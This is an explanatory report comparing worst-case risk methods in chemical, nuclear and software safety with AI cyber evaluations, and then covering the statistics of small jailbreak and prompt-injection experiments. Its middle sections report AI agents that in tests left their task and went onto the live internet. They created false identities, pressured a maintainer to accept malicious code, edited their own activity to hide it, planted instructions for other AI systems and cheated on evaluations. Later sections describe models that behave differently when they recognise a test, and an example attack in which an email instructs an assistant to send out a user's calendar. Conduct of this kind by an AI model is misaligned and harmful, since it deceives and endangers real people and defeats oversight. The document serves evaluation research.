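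Pessimistic assumptions add up faster than the uncertainty does. Take five independent sources of error, each with a standard deviation of 50 °F. An analyst who sets each one at its own 95% level adds about 82 °F five times, or 411 °F in all. But five independent errors will seldom all be bad at once. The 95% level for their sum is

1.645 × 50 × √5 ≈ 184 °F

The analyst has added more than twice the margin that a 95% standard requires. But if the errors all rise and fall together, 411 °F is correct, so the NRC wants operators to justify any assumption that the errors are independent. It also lets them leave out combinations that can't occur, such as a feature of new fuel together with the decay heat of old fuel.

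A large hidden margin can conceal mistakes. Some approved Appendix K models used a formula, the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, that later research found could overstate how well the fuel would cool, making an accident look milder. In the Federal Register (1988), the NRC let operators keep the formula in existing models because the other assumptions more than made up for the error. The agency knew this only because it had compared those models with its own realistic ones. It also withdrew permission for any model if later changes or corrections lowered its calculated peak temperature by 50 °F or more, since the margin might then no longer cover the error.

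One commenter on the 1988 rule objected that it was based on cost savings and saw nothing wrong with large conservatisms. The NRC replied that these conservatisms had served the public well in 1974, when nobody knew much about how emergency cooling would perform, but that research had since removed much of the uncertainty. It argued that keeping the extra margin could use up resources that would do more for safety elsewhere. According to the 1989 guide, Appendix K had diverted effort to analyses "with assumptions known to be nonphysical".

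For the agency, small pipe breaks were a good example of where that effort might go. They are more common than a break in the largest pipe, which is very unlikely, and their outcome depends largely on whether the equipment works and the operators recognise what is happening. A realistic calculation of how such an accident would unfold can help in writing instructions for the operators, while an unrealistic one could mislead them.

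The commenter still had a point, because a realistic method needs good data. D'Auria (2010), in *IAEA SSG-2 Deterministic Safety Analysis for NPP*, attributes the early conservative approach mostly to the difficulty of modelling the physics with limited computers and too little data. Many countries moved towards best estimates as computers and data improved. The older method remains legal in the United States, and most evaluations still followed Appendix K when the NRC relaxed the assumption about reactor power in 2000. Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015) describes excess caution as relatively common in British industry too, and lists needless size, complexity and cost among its symptoms.

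### Flaws in software

Software security deals with people who cause harm on purpose. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as a standard vocabulary for scoring the severity of individual flaws. Scorers assign a CVSS base score from 0 to 10 by assuming a reasonable worst case across the places where the software might run, so the score leaves out any particular organisation's protections.

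An organisation can use CVSS's environmental metrics to adjust a flaw's score for its own circumstances. Suppose a flaw lets anyone on the internet take over a program. A company that runs the program only on an isolated network can lower the score for its own use. A hospital that depends on the program may have reason to raise it.

None of these scores is a probability. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. Researchers have evidence of attacks on well under a tenth of published flaws, so a security team that worked through its flaws by base score alone would spend much of its time on ones that nobody attacks.

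Suppose two flaws both have a base score of 9.8, with EPSS estimates of 0.9 and 0.001. The team should fix the first one sooner, but it shouldn't ignore the second, because attackers would on average target one in a thousand such flaws within the month. EPSS estimates the chance of attacks anywhere in the world, so it doesn't measure whether a particular company's firewall would stop them or how much damage they would do.

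### How far the comparison with AI holds

All three fields use other evidence alongside the worst case. EPA requires a likelier scenario from any plant that might harm the public, and security teams can combine a severity score with local conditions and a forecast. Nuclear operators may choose either a worst-case or a realistic method, but the NRC needed realistic models to find out how cautious Appendix K was. The fields also limit what a worst case can decide. It can exempt a chemical process from further requirements or flag a software flaw for attention, but other evidence has to show how likely the harm is.

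An AI developer that publishes only a score without safeguards supplies half of such a pair. Reporting results both with and without safeguards, as Bowen and colleagues propose, comes closer to supplying both halves. But the result with safeguards is still narrower than EPA's alternative scenario, because it leaves out how many people will try to misuse the model and what outside the model would stop them.

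EPA's condition for counting a safeguard also works well for AI: the safeguard should count if it would survive the event under study. A filter on the company's servers fails this test if someone steals the model's weights. If a hostile customer uses the company's own service, the filter is still in place, and its effect depends on how well it works. In both cases, there is a stronger argument for counting the removal of dangerous material from the training data, though a thief could try to train the material back in.

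The comparison is weaker when it comes to chance, because an attacker can choose when and how to strike. A chlorine tank is no more likely to burst on a still night, and a pipe is no more likely to break when a pump is out of service. The bad conditions in the nuclear example rarely coincide because they are independent. An attacker can make bad conditions coincide, for instance by waiting until the security staff are on holiday and then using the weakest route in. Stacking pessimistic assumptions is therefore less excessive for an attacker than for a broken pipe, but it can still go too far, for instance by combining the skill and budget of a state with the recklessness of a lone amateur.

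EPA's worst-case scenario covers sabotage better than its alternative scenario does. The worst case doesn't specify a cause, so it applies whether a weld fails or a saboteur empties the tank, although it covers only one tank and a saboteur might open two. The alternative scenario draws on the plant's accident history, which is a poor guide to sabotage.

A worst-case test also sets a less certain upper limit for an AI model than for a chemical tank. A tank can't release more than it holds, and its owner can find out how much that is. Nobody can measure a model's full ability this directly, as GPT-4 Turbo's gains from better scaffolding showed. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about accident modelling, noting that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, whereas general-purpose AI operates in open-ended surroundings. In this respect AI developers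 are closer to the nuclear industry of 1974 than to that of 1988, so they have reason to keep the pessimistic test while they lack the data for a good realistic one.

Software security is the closest match, since its attackers also choose whom to attack and when. But EPSS can be trained on a steady supply of real attacks, and anyone can check its forecasts a month later. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks. Jackson and colleagues add that existing cybersecurity frameworks assume human attackers whose characteristics are fairly stable. A new AI model could let many more people exploit a flaw that previously only an expert could exploit, and a forecast based on last year's attacks would then be too low.

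## Cyber tests with safeguards off and no defenders

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which testers can let an attack run from start to finish. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds such ranges and has language models attack them, normally with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. The ranges have no security staff, which makes an attack easier than it would be in a well-run company. But the models work without human help and on a limited budget, which makes it harder. The result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what would happen in a real network.

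### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

"The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to complete control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps across all ten runs, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

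In April, Mythos Preview failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in an ordinary IT section of the range. Later results justified this caution. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in May, Mythos Preview finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With only ten runs, chance could explain the difference between three successes and six, but even one success on "Cooling Tower" shows that Mythos Preview can finish it, despite the April failure.

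AISI limited how much these models could compute, which is one reason to expect that they can do more than they did in the tests. Each run in April could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

Other conditions favoured the model. AISI told it to attack and gave it access to the network. The ranges had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real networks often have, and AISI did not penalise a model for triggering security alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

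Working out the net effect of these biases requires knowing how large each one is. Suppose a bigger budget would raise a model's success rate from the measured 3 runs in 10 to 6 in 10. If a security team then stopped two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded, the rate would fall to 2 in 10, below the measured figure. If the team stopped only one third, the rate would be 4 in 10, above the measured figure. Whether the measured rate is too high or too low for a defended network would therefore depend on the quality of the team, which can't be measured on a range without one.

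### Zero Energy

AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the most capable models. It spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and published the results on 1 December 2026. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The builders of earlier ranges had arranged vulnerabilities into a route for the attacker. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a network with "no intentionally planted route to compromise", whose security design had been reviewed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped with the review, which, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, found no complete route to the target.

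Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes AISI's technical report in detail. The simulated company keeps its corporate, management and research systems in three separate administrative domains. Staff log in through a single sign-on service, and administrators use a dedicated workstation. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the machines automatically checks for malicious activity. The models started on a machine connected to the network but had no login credentials for the company's domains. AISI told them to obtain a credential that would give them administrative control of the research systems, and gave them no hints.

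| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. This explains why The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports a time of just over five hours, although the median was 15.4 hours. The difference matters to a company with a security team, which has more time to notice a slower attack.

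AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete the range. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on any of its earlier ranges. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than AISI had allowed for each run on "The Last Ones", so the success does not seem to come from an unusually large token budget.

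### The mistake in the router

The models began in a better position than AISI had intended. A router in the range was misconfigured, and AISI's checks missed the error, so the models could reach protected internal servers from their starting machine without first breaking into the company's outward-facing ones. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as a position of "assumed compromise", security testers' term for exercises that begin as if an intruder already had a foothold.

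The 23 successes are therefore good evidence of what the Astra models can do once inside such a network, but much weaker evidence that they could get in. They also don't show that the design was insecure, because the network the models attacked differed slightly from the one the reviewers had examined. But real companies also misconfigure routers, and their reviewers miss things too. A range without such mistakes would have tested the design more fairly but represented a real company less accurately.

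AISI plans to improve the isolation between parts of the network and to test models from two starting positions, one outside and one inside. If a model succeeds from the inside and fails from the outside, AISI will know which part of the attack it could not complete.

### Which conditions help the model

The table compares Zero Energy with a case where someone uses the public version of Astra to attack a real company from outside. A test overstates the danger where its conditions are easier for the attacker than in that case, and understates it where they are harder.

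| Condition | In the test | Direction of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | Cyber safeguards off | Overstates |
| Human responders | No security team, and no person or AI responding to incidents | Overstates |
| Starting access | Internal servers within reach, but no passwords | Overstates |
| Patches | Software updates from before September 2026 | Overstates for a company that updates promptly, understates for one that is further behind |
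| Windows credential protection | One feature off, because it did not work well in the simulation | Overstates for a company that uses it |
| Computing budget | Limited | Understates for an attacker who can pay more |
| Human help | None | Understates |
| Software around the model | Could be better | Understates |
| Internet access | None | Understates |
| Size and contents of the network | Small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Unclear |
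| Goal | One administrator credential | Overstates if the harm requires further steps |

The network's size and contents could bias the result either way. A small network gives an attacker less to explore. But Zero Energy also lacked real users, who make mistakes, and old systems, which often have flaws that nobody can repair, so it may have been harder to attack than an ordinary company. AISI notes that a network entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today, since most organisations use cloud services to manage identities and security. Those services may be harder to break into than the systems they replace, or they may add new ways in.

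The Astra models scored 100% on this range, so a larger budget or a human assistant could not have made them succeed more often, although either might have made them faster or let them defeat a harder range. Adding a security team or repairing the router could only have lowered their score. GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with a favourable start and no defenders, so harder conditions could not have lowered its score, but more money, better software or a skilled human partner might have raised it.

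The directions also depend on what the test is compared with. If the attacker has an open-weight model as capable as Astra and has removed its refusals, the first row no longer overstates the risk. AISI reported in July 2026 that recent open models matched closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier on cyber tasks, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, uses a lag of 4 to 6 months and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Since Astra was released in September 2026, that lag would mean they arrive between January and March. But AISI cautioned in July that the gap it measured could not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its measurements make the date a reasonable planning assumption, but don't support much more than that.

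### A floor, and a warning about hardened organisations

AISI calls its findings on the Astra models "a conservative estimate" and "a floor, not a ceiling". Haigh warns that the findings do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. Both statements can be true because AISI is describing the models' capabilities, which are only one part of what determines whether an attack on a defended organisation succeeds.

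The Astra models can take over this network under these conditions. The result is a lower bound on their ability, because AISI did not give them the best possible software, an unlimited budget or a human guide. Barnett and Thiergart add that a result supports statistical predictions only about tasks drawn from the same set as those in the test. Twelve successes out of twelve are a good reason to expect a thirteenth on Zero Energy, but we can't use them to estimate the success rate against a bank with security analysts on duty overnight, because AISI didn't sample from networks of that kind.

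"Conservative" is also only partly right. It fits the budget and the lack of human help, but not the router, the missing responders or the disabled Windows feature. The result isn't a reliable floor for what the models could do in an attack from outside the network, because they were able to skip part of such an attack.

Infosecurity Magazine also quotes Haigh as saying that the tests provide no evidence that a model "could evade a capable security operations team". He believes that such attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if the defenders react in time. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has some separate evidence on stealth. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, Irregular's measure of staying undetected, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was much better than Sol at finding a way through a network but, on Irregular's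 tests, hardly better at avoiding notice. This is a reason to think that the missing defenders matter a lot to the Zero Energy result, but we don't know how much, because nobody has run the same attack with a security team present.

Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This may not contradict AISI's results on Zero Energy, which AISI describes as a hardened network, or OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning across the three. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model can earn that rating through its skill with unknown flaws in hardened systems, or by devising and carrying out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy had strong technical controls but nobody watching it, and Irregular's word "fully" allows for targets that are less hardened.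 Comparing the results therefore requires knowing which protections each source means by the word.

Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could by themselves compromise some share of real British company networks. Zero Energy alone wouldn't justify this conclusion, but he combines it with the NCSC's knowledge of how companies commonly protect themselves. The simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. If so, the test's lack of defenders matters less for those companies, many of which may not have a capable security team either. The test result is much stronger evidence that models could compromise a poorly protected company than that they could compromise a well-protected one.

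The NCSC treats the result as a reason to reassess particular networks. It tells organisations to regard any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours, and to take old systems offline if they can't be patched or monitored. EPA similarly uses its worst-case chemical release to decide who has to do more work.

### What happened when the internet was real

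AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. The Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, adds that AISI separately monitored the models' actions to keep them within the test. Earlier in the year, AISI normally gave models live internet access during cyber tests, because a capable human attacker would have it and the models needed to download tools.

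AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident in July 2026, when AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It ran seven models on the ranges 122 times in all. The models ran as agents, meaning that they worked through a task over many steps using software tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

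In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project, which would have exposed anyone who used it. The agent created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems. One left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

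AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, though some of the actions had limited effects in contained circumstances.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI thinks they did so to complete their task. The task's difficulty contributed, as did a mistake in the instructions that led the agent in some runs to believe no solution existed within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed. Another factor was that AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. It had not previously been clear that a model with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, needed that instruction.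 AISI did have some warning, since on 21 July it had reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), but these rates are a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity and some later agents were building on what an earlier one had left. AISI had also switched off the companies' cyber classifiers, and it says that these versions of the models are not commercially available.

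Similar incidents have occurred in tests that were not meant to have internet access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber test runs and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained access to a real organisation's systems. This rate, about one in 47,000, is not comparable with AISI's 10 in 122, because most of Anthropic's runs presumably had no route to the internet.

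The July incident is nevertheless rare evidence about a safeguard that most ranges leave out, which is the people an agent might try to deceive. On a range without people, nobody can reject an attempt at deception. Here, a real maintainer rejected the attempt, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. These people were part of the system in which harm would have occurred, and no test of the model alone could have measured their effect. One refusal can't establish how reliable maintainers are, though, and AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

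### Simulating the same kind of attack

In September, AISI used simulations with no real people or projects to study whether models would carry out supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts software that the eventual victims trust. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, carried out such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra created false identities and submitted malicious code to simulated open-source projects.

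The 29.2% rate does not apply to the public product's tasks as a whole, because most users don't ask a model to solve a hard security challenge in which corrupting someone else's software would be a useful shortcut. On the tasks in the simulation, the product's rate would probably also be lower, since its classifiers might stop some of the attacks. If they stopped nine in ten, the rate would be 2.9%. But classifiers may work less well here than against ordinary misuse, because the user has made no harmful request for a filter to detect. Only a safeguard that examines the model's actions could catch the attack.

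Even 29.2% isn't a reliable upper limit for those tasks. AISI's experience in July suggests that models are more likely to break the rules when a task seems impossible, and a classifier that blocked a legitimate step could create that impression and lead the model to try another route. Nobody has shown that this happens with Astra, but the possibility is a reason to measure the product with its classifiers on, rather than subtract an assumed benefit from the result without them.

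The comparison between the two models is also uncertain. In OpenAI's own test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol often exceeded its authorised scope and Astra never did, whereas AISI found a higher rate of unrequested attacks in Astra. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, finds it unintentionally comical that OpenAI had praised Astra for respecting task boundaries. The results can both be correct, because the tests gave the models different tasks and different ways to go wrong. But the conflicting rankings show that a single test can't measure a model's overall tendency to stay within bounds.

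A model may also behave differently in a simulation than it would against real people. Anthropic's three incidents suggest that this varies between models. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 correctly inferred that it was on the live internet, then went back to believing it was in a simulation and continued. A newer internal prototype concluded that the target was real and stopped. Astra's 29.2% in simulation would overstate what it would do outside if it behaved like that prototype, but would be a better guide if it behaved like Opus 4.7. AISI's evidence on what the agents believed in July is mixed.

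### Realism and containment

After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made three changes with the NCSC's support and could resume most testing. It had tightened controls on internet access, begun to monitor tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. Each change makes the tests safer but can also affect what they measure.

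Of these controls, the limits on internet access most clearly make the tests less realistic. AISI had given its agents internet access because an attacker would have it, and an agent without it may fail because it lacks a tool or document that any real attacker could download. AISI therefore wants network controls that allow some connections and block others, and it now requires testers to justify internet access in each case. Testers can recover some of the lost realism by supplying the necessary tools in advance, but only the tools they have thought of, whereas an attacker can look for more.

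Monitoring can be built to block actions as well as report them. In July, general security monitoring alerted AISI only after the agents had contacted real people. Ollie Whitehouse, NCSC's chief technology officer, said in the NCSC's statement on these incidents that detection after the fact would not be enough. But when an automatic block stops an attack, the tester learns only that the model tried it, and has to find out some other way whether it would have worked.

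Under the new approach to design, testers assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, so they limit in advance how far it could get. AISI is also adding checks that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. This should make tests of ability more accurate, since a model can no longer fail because of a mistake in its instructions. It also removes some of the pressure that led agents to break the rules in July. Testers now need a separate test to see how a model behaves under that pressure. They can create it in a closed simulation like the one in September, without exposing any real maintainer to the model's actions.

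Isolating a model from the internet matters mostly when the model fails. The Astra models took over Zero Energy without internet access, so isolation did not hide their ability to do it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but a real attacker using it would be online, so its failures are weaker grounds for ruling out a successful attack than they would have been with a connection.

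## What a small attack experiment can establish

Many attack experiments are much smaller than Zero Energy. A small, stylised experiment has few trials, a simplified task, a scoring rule the tester chooses and a static attack, which the tester fixes in advance rather than adapting it to the defence.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an AI assistant that reads email will obey commands from strangers. The tester writes ten short emails, each containing the same sentence telling the assistant to send the user's calendar to a certain address. The tester switches off the usual mail filter, asks the assistant to summarise each email, and counts a success whenever the assistant sends anything to that address. The attack succeeds with three of the ten emails.

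### What three successes in ten support

One successful attack is enough to show that the assistant can fail in this way, provided the tester has checked that the assistant sent the calendar. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a successful attack demonstrates a vulnerability but doesn't show how consistently the attack works or how much effort it takes.

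The experiment can also show what caused the failure. Suppose the tester deletes the planted sentence, runs the same emails again and gets no successes. The difference between three successes and none is weak evidence by itself, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about 21% of the time. But if the address appears only in the planted sentence, the assistant must have got it from there.

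Finally, the experiment can show that one condition is worse than another in this set-up. Suppose the assistant has a standing instruction to ignore commands in emails, and removing it raises the number of successful attacks from three in ten to nine in ten. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, a gap at least that large would occur about 2% of the time if the instruction made no difference. A rise from three to six would be much less convincing, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 37% of the time. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview also differed by three successes in their ten runs each on "The Last Ones".

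The experiment can't show by itself how often the assistant will fail in use. That depends on how many real emails contain such commands, how well attackers write them and how many the filter would stop. The experiment also can't rule out other weaknesses, since an assistant that ignored this sentence ten times might still obey a differently worded one.

### Ten runs and three hundred

Even for emails just like the tester's, three successes in ten leave the underlying success rate very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. The usual formula, for an observed rate r in n trials, is

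r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula works badly for small tests. With no successes, r is zero and the interval has zero width, as though the tester were certain that the attack never works. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals in the paper's simulations contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

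The exact method, also called Clopper-Pearson, avoids this problem.

| Result | Usual formula | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 successes in 10 | 2% to 58% | 7% to 65% |
| 0 in 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 0 in 300 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.2% |

When none of n trials succeeds, the exact upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), the success rate at which a tester would still see no successes 2.5% of the time. A tester who cares only about the upper limit can replace 0.025 with 0.05, which lowers the limit to 26% for ten trials and 1.0% for 300. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. For three successes in ten trials, the Wilson interval is still very wide, at about 11% to 60%.

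These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If the tester writes only ten emails and runs each of them thirty times, the 300 results may contain little more information than ten, because an assistant that ignores an email once will probably ignore it again. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the standard correction for grouping did not give reliable intervals in small tests with grouped questions like these.

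### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If the attempts are independent, the formula from the gpt-oss study for success within k attempts simplifies to

1 − (1 − p)^k

A safeguard that fails on 0.1% of attempts has a 74% chance of getting through a 300-attempt test without failing. Even if it passes, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attacks.

Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar with Llama 2, an older open-weight model. They first sent it 50 harmful requests once each, without any attack, and none of their scoring methods counted any answer as a success. They then asked for 100 answers to each request, with the wording unchanged. A language model used to score the answers counted at least one as a success for half of the requests. A cruder method, which only checked for typical refusal phrases, did so for every request, but some of the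 answers it accepted were incoherent or irrelevant.

The formula also assumes that every request is equally hard. In practice a model may answer some requests fairly readily and refuse others almost every time. The easier ones succeed early, so further attempts bring fewer new successes than the formula predicts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this with

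S(N) = 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

Here S(n) is the share of requests that succeed at least once in n attempts, N is a larger number of attempts, and α describes how difficulty varies across requests. For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the formula predicts that 80% will succeed within 1,000. If all requests were equally hard, the prediction would be more than 99.9%. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The fitted values apply only to the attack, model, scorer and set of requests they came from.

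### Errors that more trials don't remove

A confidence interval covers sampling error, which is chance variation in how many trials succeed. If the tester sent 3,000 emails containing the same sentence, the interval would narrow, but it would still describe only that sentence, not better-written commands or a user with a crowded inbox.

The test requests may also be a poor sample of what the tester cares about. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a Microsoft paper, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answers many such requests isn't necessarily unsafe, and adding more requests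 of the same kind wouldn't help show whether it is.

The scoring method can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translated requests into less widely used languages, with 50 requests to each of three models. Phrase matching counted 144 of the 150 attacks as successes (96%), while a language model scoring the same attacks counted four (2.7%). The researchers reviewed 50 final answers from one of the tested models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. These answers contained no refusal, so phrase matching could count them as successes. If all 150 cases are treated as independent, an exact confidence interval stays above 90% for the first figure and below 10% for the second. Neither interval accounts for how much the result changes with the scoring method.

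Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real deployment. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, more trials will only measure that better behaviour more precisely.

### When two success rates can be compared

Testers often compare attack success rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that one attack is more effective than another. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the comparison is meaningful if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

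One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an established one. For its own attack, the study generated 392 responses to each request and counted the request as a success if the most promising response succeeded. The established attack got one response per request. If a single response succeeds just 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%. The difference between 89% and 31% therefore doesn't show which attack works better with the same number of tries.

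Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated each of a set of requests 50 times on a version of Llama 2, without any attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attacks scored 88% on that model with about the same number of tries. The two studies used different scorers, so the five-point gap is not exact, but the similar results suggest that much of that attack's apparent success may have come from repetition.

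A claim that one attack is more effective than another has to specify the number of attempts, because changing that number can reverse the ranking. In one comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that could use up to 25 responses led a one-response attack by 32 percentage points. When each could use up to five, the first attack trailed by 50 points. Nguyen and colleagues had also changed how the first attack searched for a successful wording, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Feng and colleagues found a case in which one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

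The second condition, accurate measurement, can fail even when both tests use the same scorer. Let a be the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the scorer recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average the measured rate will be

h × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, but whose measured rates are 46% and 60%, even though the scorer is right 80% of the time on each. This happens if the scorer counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second. The second system looks less safe only because the scorer makes different mistakes on its answers. Testers can detect this by having people check a sample of answers from each system, but they would miss it if they looked only at overall accuracy.

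### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

Testers would need about 3.7 million independent trials without a failure to show by counting failures that the failure rate is below one in a million. Few testers can run that many, yet *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that failures nobody saw in development are likely to become prominent in deployment because people use the models so much.

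Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a small test. They estimate the probability that each query will produce the bad behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability, rather than recording only whether it did. A query that doesn't produce the behaviour in one try may still produce it 1% of the time. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities rise as the test includes more queries.

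Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−b)

where C and b are constants fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose that one query in 100 has a probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. In powers of ten these are −3 and −2, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, it will be about −1.33 for one query in 10,000 and −0.89 for one in 100,000. The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce the behaviour about 13% of the time, although nothing in the test of 1,000 did so much more than 1% of the time.

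For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusals write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from small samples of these queries and checked them against much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes in their worst-query tests, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

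A factor of ten is a large error when the forecast is 5%, but a forecast with that error may still help distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a billion. Most of these tests measured a model's chance of producing one particular sentence, which takes little computation but misses other harmful answers. The forecasts also worked in a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. None of the experiments extended to the billions of queries that a popular product receives.

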